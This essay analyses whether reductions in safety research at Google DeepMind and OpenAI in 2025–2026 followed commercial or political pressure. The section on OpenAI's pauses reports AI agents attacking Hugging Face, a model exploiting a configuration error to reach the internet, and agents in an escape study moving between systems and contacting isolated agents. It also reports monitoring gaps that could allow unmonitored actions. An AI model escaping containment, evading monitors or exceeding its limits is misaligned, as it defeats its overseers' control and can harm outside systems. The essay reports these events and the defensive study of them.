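In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former employees, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the report described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The scientists attributed the rules to competition. According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog post on joshuaberkowitz.us, Google DeepMind replied that the process told researchers early on what they could publish and that the company still released hundreds of papers a year.

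The rules could affect safety research even if Google introduced them to protect ideas for new products. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Evaluations are meant to find weaknesses, and researchers who expect a company to block an unflattering paper may also avoid starting such projects. Gun researchers similarly gave up permitted work after 1996, though here the fear would come from the employer's commercial interests.

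The company still published at least one major safety paper in the same week. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Fortune (2025) covered the paper on 4 April, three days after the Financial Times story. But it is a position paper and contains little that reflects badly on Google's products, so its publication does not show that the company would also have approved a study of a serious flaw in Gemini.

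In April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", in the words of its *Building for our AI future*. In August 2026 it announced that its AI responsibility team of about 90 people would move the other way, to the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how chatbots affect people's psychology, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

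Google presented the transfer as part of a wider integration of DeepMind with the rest of the company. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Google's Helen King said the team would keep its computing power and staff and continue to publish (Darth Sahara, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, 2026, in Russian). The transfer was due in September, so it is too early to see any effect on publications. However, the transfer gives the company's lobbyists more influence over the researchers, so political pressure could reach them more easily.

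### Pauses and new safety work in 2026

OpenAI restricted its work several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It announced on 18 August that it had paused training aimed at new releases for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits the company set.

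OpenAI used the September pause to study whether its agents could escape from restricted environments. Teams of agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. The company fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

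The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

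This was additional safety research, and OpenAI published some of it within weeks. The pauses may also have delayed some evaluations, because the Associated Press reported that the September pause covered evaluations of the most capable models as well as training. But eleven days is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model.

There is less evidence of new staff. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, five months before it reorganised his team. By about June, Google DeepMind had announced an investment in research on multi-agent safety, which concerns groups of interacting AI systems. The three-conference dataset does not show whether either company's annual number of safety papers rose or fell after 2024. Neither company appears to publish how many people work on safety.

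### Comparing the dates

The table lists the main changes beside events that could explain them. The dates for the publication limits and the shortened tests are those of the press reports, because nobody has published when either began.

| Change | Political events before it | Commercial events before it | Incidents before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in Google DeepMind's papers, 2023–24 | No hostile US government | Success of ChatGPT, Google's "code red" in late 2022 | None known |
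| End of Superalignment, May 2024 | No hostile US government | Computing shortage, fight over control of OpenAI | None known |
| DeepMind publication limits, reported April 2025 | Trump's return, Vance's Paris speech | Race with OpenAI | None known |
| Shorter tests at OpenAI, reported April 2025 | Trump's return, Vance's Paris speech | Race with Google, Meta and xAI | None known |
| Preparedness reorganisation, July 2026 | Blacklisting of Anthropic, June order on testing | Planned sale of shares | Attack on Hugging Face |
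| OpenAI pauses and shelved model, August–September 2026 | June order on testing | None that favoured a delay | Attack on Hugging Face, September escape |
| Transfer of Google's responsibility team, September 2026 | Blacklisting of Anthropic, June order on testing | Delayed models, new leadership at DeepMind | Attack on Hugging Face, by a rival's agents |

The cutbacks best match commercial events, while the pauses best match incidents. The first two changes came before the hostility from Washington, so they are the strongest evidence against a political explanation. The publication limits may also have begun before Trump's return. Strauss and colleagues' figures are consistent with an earlier start, to the extent that their 2024 data can be trusted.

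Timing is weak evidence for the commercial explanation, because developers release competing models every few weeks and almost any decision at OpenAI or Google will closely follow a rival's move. Better evidence comes from what happened to work unrelated to AI safety. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that by July 2026 Google had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator. No politician had attacked protein research or generated video as a threat to innovation, so a general shift of money and people towards the main products is a simpler explanation for the losses in safety research as well.

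Google had good reason to make such a shift. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release deadlines in 2026, and engineers blamed the company's neglect of coding skills, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. In early August Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and its new operational head reported directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers thought DeepMind was losing its independence, which Google denied. The transfer of the responsibility team followed within a month.

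The employees who spoke to reporters also blamed competition. Most were anonymous, and some had left on bad terms. They would know whether they had enough time and computing power, but perhaps not what executives had discussed with officials. One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so isolated from each other that it was hard to tell what the company had promised. The employees didn't mention a political motive, but given these limits, that is only moderate evidence that there was none.

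By the summer of 2026, some political pressure also favored caution. The June executive order encouraged companies to submit models for tests of hacking skills, and after the attack on Hugging Face, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers about their agents. Those letters may have made OpenAI more cautious, but neither they nor the order required a pause, and the September pause had an immediate cause inside the company. OpenAI also had a financial interest in preventing another break-in before it sold shares, so the pauses are weak evidence that it had put safety ahead of business.

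### Where politics may have contributed

Competition does more damage when the law doesn't require every developer to run the same tests, because a company then has more to gain by skipping them. The Decoder noted that in April 2025 OpenAI and its rivals had made only voluntary commitments to the American and British authorities, and that European rules on evaluating the most powerful models were still to come. Google may have felt freer to publish its Gemini report late because the new administration in Washington cared little about promises made to its predecessor, though no one has reported that Google reasoned this way. But political support without binding rules did not protect OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company dissolved under an administration that supported AI safety.

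The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic led to a more direct loss at Google. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, according to Nolan. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June and said the agreement was the trigger.

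Turner writes in Transformer that he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal he had written for contract terms and oversight, which Hassabis passed to the company's senior policy staff. They never answered him. He left because Google had accepted the government's terms, not because anyone had told him to stop his research. This is one case, and it is unclear whether he continued the work elsewhere. A survey of people who left the large laboratories could show how many had similar reasons, and help separate political departures from those of engineers who moved to Anthropic or OpenAI for shares in a company about to list.

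### The contrast with Anthropic

Anthropic faced the same competitors and by far the most official hostility, yet its alignment team published as many entries in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025. The reported team closures and publication limits were at OpenAI and Google, which had reached agreements with the Pentagon. If political hostility were the main cause of lost research, Anthropic should have lost the most.

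OpenAI reorganised Preparedness and Google transferred its responsibility team within about six months of Anthropic's blacklisting, so fear of the same punishment may have played a part. But weakening a team that tests for biological weapons and hacking would have done little to satisfy the Pentagon, which had objected to Anthropic's limits on military use.

Commercial pressure does not affect every company equally either. Anthropic cited its rivals when it dropped its promise to pause development, but it did not publish less. The type of evidence also differs by company. A count of Anthropic's posts does not show what happened to its internal teams, and members of a dissolved OpenAI team may have kept publishing elsewhere in the company. A fair comparison would require a quarterly count of safety papers from all three companies, using one definition. Researchers could produce most of this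 count by extending Strauss and colleagues' dataset beyond March 2025 and adding the papers on DeepMind's website.
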